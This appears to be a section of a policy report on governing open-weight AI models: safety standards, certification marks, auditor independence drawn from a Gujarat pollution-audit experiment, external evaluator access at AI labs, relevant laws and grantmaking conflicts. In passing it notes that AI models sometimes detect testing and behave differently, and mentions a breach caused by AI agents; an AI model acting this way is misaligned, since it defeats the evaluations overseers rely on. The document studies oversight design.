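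Supporters of standards reply that most people who download a popular model are not attackers. These users run it as it is or adapt it for ordinary work, so its original behaviour affects them a great deal. A standard can also influence the decision to release a model, the only point at which the developer has full control. The Wikipedia experiment also suggests that filtering the training data continues to have some effect in every copy.

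How much these standards reduce serious harm depends on what people could do without the model. If equally capable models are already available, one developer's compliance changes little. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed. Models have become much more capable since then, so this conclusion only weakly supports doing nothing now. It still supports comparing a model with the alternatives when drafting standards, as Tse and colleagues also recommend.

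Both sides are partly right because they tend to have different requirements in mind. Requiring a model to refuse certain requests protects ordinary users but does almost nothing against a determined attacker. Requiring it to lack certain knowledge, even after a specified amount of retraining, gives an attacker a real but limited obstacle. A steward should report the two results separately, because a model that refuses everything could earn a high combined grade while being easy to make dangerous.

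### Who decides what "human values" means

The Sentient Foundation says it will set standards so that AGI develops with human values. No one can test that promise, however many trials they run, until someone specifies which values count and what would violate them. Suppose a model answers 300 questions about assisted dying, religious satire and how to discipline children. Assessors in Amsterdam and Jakarta could read the same answers and mark different ones as failures. People need to agree on what counts as a failure before they can calculate how many trials a test needs.

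Rough consensus does not settle this either. When an engineer objects that a protocol will overload a network, others can show that it won't. But if someone objects that a model is too willing to mock religion, the rest of the group may understand the point and still disagree, and a chair who declared the objection "answered" would only be choosing a side.

Several groups could write the standards. Developers know what their models can do, but they also have products to sell. A steward's board can decide quickly, though its members may come from a few companies in one country. Drafters could start from law or human rights treaties, which have more legitimacy than anything a nonprofit could write, but treaties are too general to use for grading a model's answers, and some national laws require censorship. The steward could also ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence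 Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The experiment showed that public input can produce usable rules, but those rules depend heavily on whom the organisers invite, and this experiment left out people outside the United States.

A steward could set a short list of worldwide minimum rules where agreement is broad, such as refusing to help with child abuse or mass killing. It could adopt them through a balanced vote that includes seats for the people most affected. On other questions, it could require each developer to publish the values it aimed for, with examples of good and bad answers, and then test whether the model follows them, which an assessor in any country could do. A model designed for a religious school and one designed for a satirical magazine could both pass, and users could see which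 they were getting.

This approach suits open-weight models because people who dislike the published values can change the model and declare their own. Its main risk is that a developer could declare bad values and still pass. The minimum rules would have to exclude the worst cases, and the steward would have to make clear that passing is a sign that the model does what its developer says, not that it is aligned with humanity.

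## Getting standards adopted and checked without owning the technology

A steward cannot order anyone to follow its standard. It doesn't own the developers' models, and open licences let people use shared code whether or not they meet the standard. The steward can only attach conditions to something developers want, such as the use of a name, a grant or a listing, or persuade buyers and legislators to set their own conditions.

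### Six levers and what a fork can ignore

| Lever | Whom it binds | What happens on breach | What a fork can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification mark | Anyone who uses the mark | They lose the mark, and the steward can sue if they keep using it | Everything, if it takes another name |
| Conformance test | Nobody | Anyone can publish the failure | The result, unless its users ask for it |
| Grant conditions | The grantee | The steward stops paying or asks for money back | Everything, unless its developers want a grant too |
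| Hosting and registry rules | Anyone who publishes on the site | The site removes the model or lists it lower | Everything, if it can reach users elsewhere |
| Buyers' requirements | Suppliers who want the contract | They lose the sale, or the buyer sues | Everything, except when selling to those buyers |
| Reference in law | Whoever the law covers | A regulator fines them or orders changes | Only what the law exempts |

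A conformance test is the cheapest way to get a standard adopted and checked, and the other ways mostly depend on it. In CNCF's programme for Kubernetes, described below, a company that uses the software only internally can run the tests and call its system conformant without applying for anything. According to CNCF, it needs to sign a form only if it wants to use the certification mark.

US law limits certification marks in ways that suit a neutral steward. A court or the trademark office can cancel the mark if its owner fails to control its use, sells the kind of product it certifies, or refuses to certify a product that meets the requirements. A steward whose sister company sells models would invite a challenge to its mark, even if the two are legally separate.

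Grant conditions become harder to enforce as the steward pays out the money. If a steward pays $200,000 in four equal parts and the developer publishes the weights after the third, the steward has only $50,000 left to withhold and cannot recall the model. Registry rules can give a steward much more influence, because most people download from the default registry and never look for another.

Buyers can make a voluntary standard nearly compulsory. US federal agencies that use encryption must choose products validated under a government standard, so companies pay laboratories to test even free encryption software. A few large hospital groups or ministries could do the same for a safety mark. In the European Union, however, public buyers who ask for a particular label must also accept equivalent ones, so a steward could not count on its mark being the only one accepted there.

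### Certified Kubernetes from application to withdrawal

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across many computers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the project, and dozens of companies sell their own versions. The Certified Kubernetes mark signals to customers that an application built for one version should run on another. CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025) reports more than 100 certified products.

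CNCF's sponsors and Kubernetes contributors share control of the Kubernetes conformance programme. The CNCF Governing Board must approve any new conformance programme and its marks. But according to Kubernetes' *Software Conformance Certification* (2017), the project's contributors decide what a certified product has to do and maintain the tests. A sponsor therefore can't quietly add a requirement that only its own product meets.

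Under the terms that CNCF had in place in 2024, a product goes through these stages:

1. **Application.** The company signs a form naming its products and accepting the terms. CNCF members and nonprofits pay no fee.
2. **Testing.** The company runs a public set of tests on its own product. No outside assessor takes part.
3. **Submission.** It sends four files, including the test logs, to a public repository. An automated program checks them, and CNCF then reviews them.
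4. **Use.** The company can display the mark and call its product "XYZ Kubernetes". It must name the version it tested, and it may not claim that CNCF endorses the product or that one product is "more certified" than another.
5. **Renewal.** Permission lasts until 12 months after the release of that Kubernetes version, or nine months after the next one, whichever is later. A company can keep the mark by certifying each new version.
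6. **Complaint.** The company may not stop customers from running the tests themselves. If a customer's results show a failure, the Linux Foundation sends a notice, and the company has 30 days to fix the product and pass again.
7. **Withdrawal.** If it doesn't, it must remove the mark from its website and marketing within another 30 days.

A product that fails could therefore carry the mark for about two months after the notice. That is tolerable when the worst result is an application that won't run, but for a safety mark, the steward should be able to suspend permission at once and publish the reason.

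Self-testing works here because any customer can repeat the test, so a company that faked its results would probably get caught. Kubernetes developers are also free to study the tests and build their products to pass, since a product that passes is compatible. Self-testing would work less well for safety, because a safety test needs some secret questions, as in AILuminate, and someone other than the developer has to ask them.

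The terms also leave a lot to the Linux Foundation's goodwill. Either side can end a company's participation by written notice without giving a reason, and the only appeal the terms provide is to a court in California. A steward that also funds some of the applicants' competitors should explain every refusal and let an outside panel review the decision.

### NATS and the trademark that stayed with its donor

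A steward can enforce a mark only if it owns the name. CNCF came close to losing NATS, software that passes messages between programs, because it didn't own the name. The company Synadia, the main developer of NATS, donated it to CNCF in 2018 but wanted it back in April 2025. Its lawyers demanded "full control of the nats.io domain name and GitHub repository", according to The Stack's *We want it back*, and the company planned to release later versions of the server under a more restrictive licence.

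CNCF's charter requires projects to hand over their trademarks, and Synadia had agreed to CNCF's rules when it became a member. heise online's *Is a split imminent?* traces the delay in transferring the NATS trademark to a dispute over it in 2018, towards which CNCF paid $10,000. Seven years later Synadia still held the registrations, and its lawyers called the charter too vague to enforce.

CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025) accepted that Synadia could stop contributing, or fork NATS and sell the result under a new name, but objected to the company taking the name, website and repositories from everyone else. On 23 April the Linux Foundation asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations. On 1 May the two sides settled, and CNCF (2025) announced that Synadia would assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation and stay involved in the project.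 Synadia's chief executive, Derek Collison, had already said that the damage was "not worth it for anyone", according to Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*.

Trademark control protected neutrality in this case. If Synadia had kept the name, the community's open version would have needed a new one, and many users would have followed the old name to the restricted product. But the settlement left the project as dependent as before on Synadia, which said it had funded nearly all the work on the server. If the company had quit, CNCF might have owned a well-known name with few engineers to maintain the software. A steward should complete the trademark transfer before it announces that it hosts a project, while the donor still wants the publicity.

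### WordPress and the owner of the update site

In the WordPress dispute, the people who controlled the name also had a business to protect. WordPress is open-source software that runs about two-fifths of the world's websites. A charity, the WordPress Foundation, owns the trademark, but it gave Automattic, a company run by WordPress's co-founder Matt Mullenweg, the exclusive right to license the trademark commercially. Mullenweg also sat on the charity's board and personally owned WordPress.org, the site from which most copies of WordPress get updates and add-ons.

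In September 2024 Mullenweg accused WP Engine, a hosting company that competes with Automattic, of misleading customers about its link to WordPress and contributing too little to the software. Automattic asked for 8% of WP Engine's revenue, in money or staff time. When WP Engine refused, Mullenweg blocked it from WordPress.org, so its customers could no longer update their sites in the normal way. WordPress.org then took over the listing of a popular WP Engine add-on and renamed it. WP Engine sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore its access and the listing while the case continued.

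Mullenweg had some reasonable points. Trademark owners have to act against confusing uses, and companies that earn a lot from open software often give little back. He also argued that nobody has a right to free service from a site he pays for. But no one independent of Automattic could decide whether WP Engine had broken a rule, or whether cutting off its customers was a fair penalty.

The right to fork didn't help WP Engine much at first. It could legally copy all the code, but its customers' sites were set up to fetch updates from an address that Mullenweg controlled. It took until June 2025 for a group of WordPress developers to launch FAIR, an alternative distribution system, with the Linux Foundation.

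A steward could avoid most of this by offering every company the same trademark licence, including its founder's company, and by limiting its grounds for removing anyone from its registry. Those grounds should include security problems and illegal content but not an unpaid trademark fee, which the steward can pursue in court without stopping anyone's updates.

### Why assessors go easy on the companies that pay them

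If developers can't test themselves, someone else has to, and the developer usually hires that assessor. An assessor who fails a client may lose next year's fee and become known to other clients as strict, while assessors known to be lenient get more work. Competition adds to the problem, because an assessor who skips part of the testing can charge less.

Psychology researchers have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial, even if they try and no one bribes them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence that commercial pressure affects credit ratings. Within one rating agency, staff who monitored complex debt products after the sale judged them more accurately than staff closer to the business side.

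Duflo and her colleagues also ran the best test so far of a remedy. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator. To prevent cosy relationships, the rules already limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and required factories to change auditors after three years. Auditors who filed false reports could lose certification. Even so, factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, much less than it cost to take the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up the readings.

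### The Gujarat experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover proper testing. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
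- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories.

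Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This is the most useful detail for a steward because it suggests the incentives mattered more than finding unusually honest auditors.

Every factory in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that pay for accuracy helped on its own. The parts also support each other. An auditor chosen by lot but paid too little would still have reason to skip the testing, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could still take a bribe.

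### How much of this applies to AI

A steward could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in amounts that rise with revenue, and the steward would assign assessors at random and pay them a fixed fee. Another assessor would repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is in one way easier for open-weight models than for Gujarat's factories, whose emissions change between visits. Published weights stay the same, and anyone with the hardware can run them.

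AI has far fewer assessments than Gujarat had audits, which weakens random checks. If each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an assessor who falsifies *k* reports faces at least one check with probability

1 − 0.8^*k*.

If the steward re-checks a random 20% of reports, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one false report when there are ten, but only a 49% chance when there are three. To raise the chance to 80% with three false reports, it would have to re-check about 42% of all reports. It may be simpler to repeat part of every assessment with a fresh sample of prompts.

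The bigger problem is that assessors of AI risk lack the agreed instruments that pollution auditors had. Two competent people who measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that somebody cheated or made a mistake. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of AI systems escaping human control has no settled methods of measurement, and that companies do not make standardised claims which an auditor could confirm or refute. Paying assessors of this risk for accuracy would make little sense, because nobody knows the right answer, and it might encourage them to copy one another.

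Advance warning is a problem in both fields. Factory operators in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, and the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most. A steward can only take away a mark, so honest reports might improve what buyers know about a model without persuading its developer to change it. The study also didn't test whether factories would pay for stricter audits of themselves, because the researchers raised the fund.

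The Gujarat approach therefore suits repeatable tests, such as measuring the share of emergency prompts that a model answers badly. It helps much less in judging whether a developer's whole approach is safe, because assessors then need to see how the company works, and the company decides what to show them.

### What assessors may see and publish at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements cover work inside the companies, not tests of published weights, but their terms are the most detailed recent examples of what a developer will concede. OpenAI's terms vary by organisation, so the table uses those for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory.

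| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length and people | Six METR staff | Six weeks; OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as its own risk team has | A handful of models, selected tests and records; more only if OpenAI agrees |
| Power over the report | No veto; can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance | Can request cuts of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
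| What the assessor may disclose about limits | Whether it thinks a cut was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected the conclusions |

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among Anthropic's categories. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will give an uncut report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see what the public can't. Apollo Research has longer access, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, and can publicly explain the limits on its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded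 Evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic's written terms are clearly better for the assessor, but the public has still seen little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that report, a much broader right than the October categories, perhaps because the work had begun in August.

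A committee of British MPs then asked about the cuts. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf to give them the missing material because it could help other developers speed up. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the cuts may be good for safety. But readers have to take METR's judgement on trust, whereas a second team could repeat the readings of Gujarat's auditors.

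Commentators disagree about how much trust METR deserves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) counters that money isn't the only tie. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR's openness about the cuts counts in its favour but doesn't remove that threat.

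Researchers criticised OpenAI's programme for a different reason. They told NPR that it fell far short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but still welcomes the choice of assessors, because OpenAI did not have to let them in.

A steward of open-weight models is in a stronger position because its assessors can download a published model, test it and report the result without the developer's permission. They need the developer's cooperation only for training data, internal records and pre-release versions, though these can be very important. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise while the developer is still training it or using it internally.

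The steward could make such access a condition of its mark. The licence might list the only permitted reasons for removing material from a report, set a date after which the assessor can publish, and let the assessor name every request the developer refused. A developer could still end the arrangement, but it would lose the mark and the public would know why.

### Where the law could give a standard force

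Voluntary incentives don't work on developers who don't want a certification mark, a grant or a particular customer. A law can bind these developers, and several recent laws allow for standards written by private bodies.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | How a steward's standard could matter | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must explain how they use recognised standards and industry best practice | Covered if large enough |
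| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers could adopt it in the safety frameworks they must publish | Covered if large enough |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Auditors could use it as a yardstick | Size matters here too |
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Official standards bodies could adopt its text | Covered, with some exemptions |

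California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it does not require any particular standard. The developer must then follow its framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company wrote a steward's standard into its framework, that voluntary promise would become enforceable, though the company could still drop the standard by publishing a new framework with its reasons for the change.

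New York's law is similar but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law may be more useful to a steward because it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who only compare a company's conduct with its own promises can't say much about whether those promises were any good. A published standard would give them something else to compare the conduct with. The audits will also have the same problem as those in Gujarat if developers choose and pay the auditors.

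SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure. Few of a steward's grantees will come near these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the data-filtering experiment described earlier took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than one four-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a large open model is also outside SB 53 unless they use that much computing power themselves. The state laws can therefore apply to the large company that releases a model but not to the many people who modify it afterwards.

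The EU gives developers a stronger reason to follow a standard. Under the AI Act, a developer that meets a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers unless a regulator shows otherwise. Only the three official European standards bodies can write these standards, at the European Commission's request, so a steward would have to send experts to their committees or offer them its text. The process is slow, and the first standards under the Act missed their 2025 deadline. Meanwhile, developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025.

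The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines also exclude developers who charge for the model, so Sentient's OML models, which earn revenue for their builders, might not qualify. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

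When a standard has legal force, companies also have more reason to pack a vote on it, as the steel companies did over the electrical code. A steward should therefore settle its voting rules before it seeks legal force for its standards.

### A strict mark or a lenient one

Where the law doesn't require a mark, developers will apply for it only if it is worth more to them than the cost and the risk of failing. Few may apply if the requirements are strict, but buyers may learn very little from a mark that is easy to get.

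Suppose half of 100 models are safe. A lenient test costs almost nothing, so every developer applies, and it passes all the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones. A strict test passes 90% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones, but only 30 developers apply, 20 of them with safe models.

| | Lenient mark | Strict mark |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the mark | 90 | 19 |
| Share of those that are safe | 56% | 95% |
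| Models without the mark | 10 | 81 |
| Share of those that are safe | 0% | 40% |

A buyer learns a lot from seeing the strict mark and hardly anything from seeing the lenient one. When a mark is missing, the buyer learns more if it is the lenient one. Every model that fails the lenient test is unsafe, but 32 safe models lack the strict mark, mostly because their developers never applied. A lenient mark is therefore good for keeping the worst models out of a registry, and a strict one is better for a hospital choosing a model for its patients.

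A steward can start with an easy test and tighten it on a published timetable. CNCF is doing this with a newer mark for platforms that run AI software. The number of certified platforms rose from 18 to 31 in about four months, according to Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Nearly Doubles Certified Kubernetes AI Platforms, Adds Agentic Workflow Validation* (2026). CNCF (2026) introduced stricter requirements at the same time, and it is too early to know how many platforms will stay certified. Platform companies also gain customers by being compatible, whereas a developer that fails a safety test may gain more by ignoring the mark.

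Tightening the standard works only if the steward is willing to see well-known organizations lose its mark, including donors and grantees. It should commit to each new threshold before it knows who would fail. Otherwise the companies that already hold the mark will ask for a delay, and the steward will want to agree because it can cite the number of holders as proof of success.

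## Running the grants programme

A steward that gives grants influences which open models and tools get built, as well as how people judge them. Careless grantmaking can weaken the steward's standards, because a developer who hopes for a grant next year will be slow to criticise a draft rule or complain about a lenient assessor.

### Who should decide at each stage

| Stage | Who should decide | What to publish |
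|---|---|---|
| Aims and budget | Governing board | The purpose, the total and the likely number of awards |
| Call | Grants staff | Deadline, size of awards, criteria and their weights |
| Eligibility | Grants staff, using a checklist | The checklist |
| Review | Outside reviewers, who score separately | Reviewers' names, after the round |
| Decision | A grants panel that writes no standards | How the panel used the scores |
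| Contract | The steward's director and lawyer | The standard contract |
| Staged payment | One person checks the work, another pays | Which milestones each project reached |
| Evaluation | Outsiders who did not choose the project | Results, including failures |
| Announcement | Grants staff | Every award and amount, and the number of refusals by reason |

The board should decide what the money is for, since it is accountable for the budget, but it should not choose which projects get grants. It can appoint the grants panel for fixed terms and approve the panel's list of projects as a whole. It should be able to reject a single project only for a reason it named in advance, such as fraud or a legal bar.

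Some funders already publish much of this. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) includes an eligibility checker and lists the funding tiers, timeline and criteria. In a 2026 call for work on young people's wellbeing, OpenAI also told applicants how much each criterion mattered, giving high weight to research methods and feasibility, and medium weight to whether a project could continue after the grant.

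Careful selection can take months. NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation that supports open-source projects, named 47 winners in October from a call that closed in April. That is a long wait in AI, where a model worth building in April may be out of date by October. Rolling review gives faster answers, but the panel has to judge each application against ones it saw weeks ago, and without seeing later ones. Rolling review also favours insiders, who hear about the programme first and apply while the most money is left. A deadline every month or two would keep most of the speed and let the panel compare applications side by side.

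Publishing the names of rejected teams could hurt their chances with other funders. The steward can instead publish how many it rejected and why, and give each team its own scores and comments, which the team may make public. Appeals should cover mistakes in procedure, such as a reviewer judging a friend's application, but not the panel's opinion of the work.

### Why standards writers should not choose grantees

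If the person who drafted a steward's rule on filtering training data also sits on the steward's grants panel, applicants will tend to praise filtering. The panel may favour teams that use the drafter's preferred method, and the drafter can then cite those teams' results as evidence for the rule. A developer with a better method would struggle to get a grant or a fair hearing.

Each EU country has a single accreditation body, which checks whether testing laboratories and certifiers are competent. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) bars this body from advising those organisations, competing with them or owning shares in them. It also bars the body's staff from making decisions based on assessments they carried out themselves. A steward could copy that rule by having one person report that a model failed and someone else decide whether it loses the mark.

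Keeping the people who write standards entirely out of the grants programme would waste their knowledge of which tests and tools are missing. They could publish a list of needs before the board sets its funding aims, and answer the panel's technical questions in writing. They should not score applications, and they should not learn who applied until the round is over.

A steward could pay another organisation to choose its grantees. An IRS ruling describes a private foundation that funds two foreign organisations, which screen possible grantees themselves. The steward would lose some say over where its money went, but applicants would have less reason to flatter its standards committee. The steward would still have to check that the other organisation was independent of the steward's own founders and donors.

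### The Sentient Foundation's $42 million programme

On 23 June 2026 the Sentient Foundation announced the Open Source AGI Grant and Investment Program, according to 中华网. The grant track funds researchers, open-source maintainers, independent developers and public-interest projects. The foundation takes no shares in return, claims no ownership and does not restrict how the project develops later. The investment track funds start-ups and teams building businesses around open-source AI, on standard terms that the foundation calls founder-friendly.

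The launch accounts do not divide the $42 million between the tracks, although the split largely determines what kind of programme this is. With half the money, the foundation could make 420 grants of $50,000. With a tenth, it could make 84, and the programme would mostly be a venture fund. The foundation can also recover money it invests, so a dollar invested may cost it much less than a dollar granted.

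Applicants can keep part of their work closed, but The Next Web reports that at least one critical element must be openly available and contribute meaningfully to adoption, innovation or the growth of the ecosystem. A company that keeps its model private could still have a case for qualifying if it opens the software developers use to connect to it. A reasonable argument for this rule is that a start-up that gives everything away may not survive. The foundation cites successful projects such as llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, as evidence that partial openness works. But llama.cpp's code is all open, so its success is weak evidence that companies can succeed by opening only one part.

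The foundation assesses applications on technical ability, effect on the ecosystem, openness and long-term potential. Safety is not a separate criterion, which is odd for an organisation that wants to set safety standards. Reviewers may consider safety under another heading, but applicants can't tell how much it counts.

The planned advisory council will help to set priorities, but neither launch account identifies who scores applications or approves awards. The accounts also don't explain whether supporters such as Alibaba Cloud and the investment company Franklin Templeton provide money, advice or only their names. They name no recipients, and it is unclear whether the foundation has made any awards since. The programme reviews applications on a rolling basis, so a regularly updated public list of awards would be an easy way to answer several of these questions.

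### When the steward owns part of a firm it may certify

A grant gives a steward a reason to hope that a developer succeeds. Owning shares in the developer also gives the steward a financial interest in whether the developer passes its safety test. Suppose a steward pays $500,000 for 5% of a start-up, which values the company at $10 million. The start-up then applies for the steward's safety mark, which hospitals require. If it passes, investors value it at $20 million and the steward's stake is worth $1 million. If it fails, the company is worth $4 million and the stake $200,000. The steward's decision therefore changes the value of its stake by $800,000. Even if the steward's staff ignored this, the start-up's competitors would not believe that they had.

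The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* requires them to be independent of the developer, its competitors, and any other business with an economic interest in the system. The rule does not cover a steward's voluntary mark, but under a similar rule, a steward with shares in a start-up could not certify that company or its rivals. The Sentient Foundation might fail to meet such a rule even if it invested in no companies, because Sentient Labs could compete with developers who want the mark.

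An assessor's funder can also have a financial interest. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach caused by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving expects much more money if two companies list on the stock market. This doesn't show that Redwood was lenient with anyone, but a steward that funds assessors should disclose what its donors own.

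The simplest solution is for the steward to give grants or lend money without taking shares. A lender still wants the company to survive, but doesn't gain when its value rises. If the steward wants to invest, it could place the shares in a separate fund with a different board and send any profits to an unrelated charity. It could also leave certification of those companies and their competitors to another body. Selling the shares just before a company applies for the mark would help less, because the price would depend on whether buyers expected the company to pass.

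### US rules on program-related investments

A US private foundation normally pays a 10% tax on any investment that puts its charitable purposes at risk, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*. Program-related investments are exempt. The IRS requires that such an investment:

- mainly serves the foundation's charitable purposes
- does not have income or a rise in value as a significant purpose
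- is not meant to influence legislation or support a political candidate.

The investment must also be one the foundation would not have made without the charitable purpose. It helps to check whether an investor interested only in profit would probably have accepted the same terms.

Examples in the U.S. Treasury's *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments* show which investments qualify. If a foundation buys $100,000 of a company's shares and spends the dividends on charity, the investment does not qualify, because only the income helps the foundation's charitable work. The Federal Register (2016) added an example that does qualify. In it, a foundation buys shares in a company set up to develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries, a project that drug companies had turned down because it would earn too little. The company must publish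 its research and sell the vaccine to those people at a price they can afford, but it can charge others the market rate.

A steward could follow the vaccine example by investing in a company that builds safety tests for languages where few customers would pay for them. The contract could require the company to publish the tests and let small developers use them cheaply. The investment would be harder to justify if venture investors were competing to fund the company.

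Sentient's "standard" investment terms would therefore be a problem if these rules applied to it, but they would not by themselves disqualify its investments. In another of the regulations' examples, a foundation buys shares in a recycling business on the same terms as earlier investors and may make a large profit. The investment qualifies because those investors cared about the environment and the business could not raise enough money from anyone else. The Treasury and the IRS also say it can be good evidence of a foundation's charitable motives if the foundation plans from the start to sell once the charitable purpose no longer requires the investment.

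The rules apply to private foundations, so they may not cover a steward that is a public charity or a foreign nonprofit. They also do not address certification, so an investment can pass every IRS test and still give the steward an $800,000 financial interest in approving a model.

Private foundations have extra paperwork when they fund anything other than a public charity, such as most start-ups and informal developer groups. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must look into the recipient's history and managers before paying. The recipient must agree in writing to report every year, open its books, and repay any money it doesn't use for the agreed purpose. The foundation must then report the grant to the IRS. The IRS applies the same requirements to loans and program-related investments. In one case, a foundation left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake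 after the deadline, and the IRS still treated the grant as taxable.

Grants to individual developers come under separate rules. A private foundation generally needs advance IRS approval of its procedure for choosing individuals. According to the Federal Register, if the IRS has not objected by the 45th day after the foundation submits the procedure, the foundation can treat it as approved until it hears otherwise.

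### How two other programmes choose

The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund pays community groups to explore AI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gives grants to open-source AI developers.

| | Sentient's programme | People-First AI Fund, 2026 | a16z's third batch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $42m, grants and investments | $50m | Total not announced |
| Who it is for | Researchers, developers and start-ups | US charities, mostly with budgets of $0.5m to $10m | Hackers, researchers and small teams |
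| What the funder takes | Nothing for grants; terms for investments not published | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recipients named at announcement | None | 163 | 8 |

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that nearly 3,000 organisations applied in 2025. The fund awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, or about 7%, in a first wave, and a further $9.5 million in a second wave. In 2026 the foundation accepted applications for a month and named the recipients 11 weeks after the deadline. The fund now supports fewer groups, and the average award has risen from about $195,000 in the first wave to about $307,000.

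A steward could usefully copy the fund's product-agnostic rule, which also applies to choosing grantees. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* promises that an applicant's choice of AI tools will not affect its chances of getting a grant. The Sentient Foundation could make the same promise about ROMA and the other Sentient products, then publish which tools its grantees use so that people could check whether it kept the promise.

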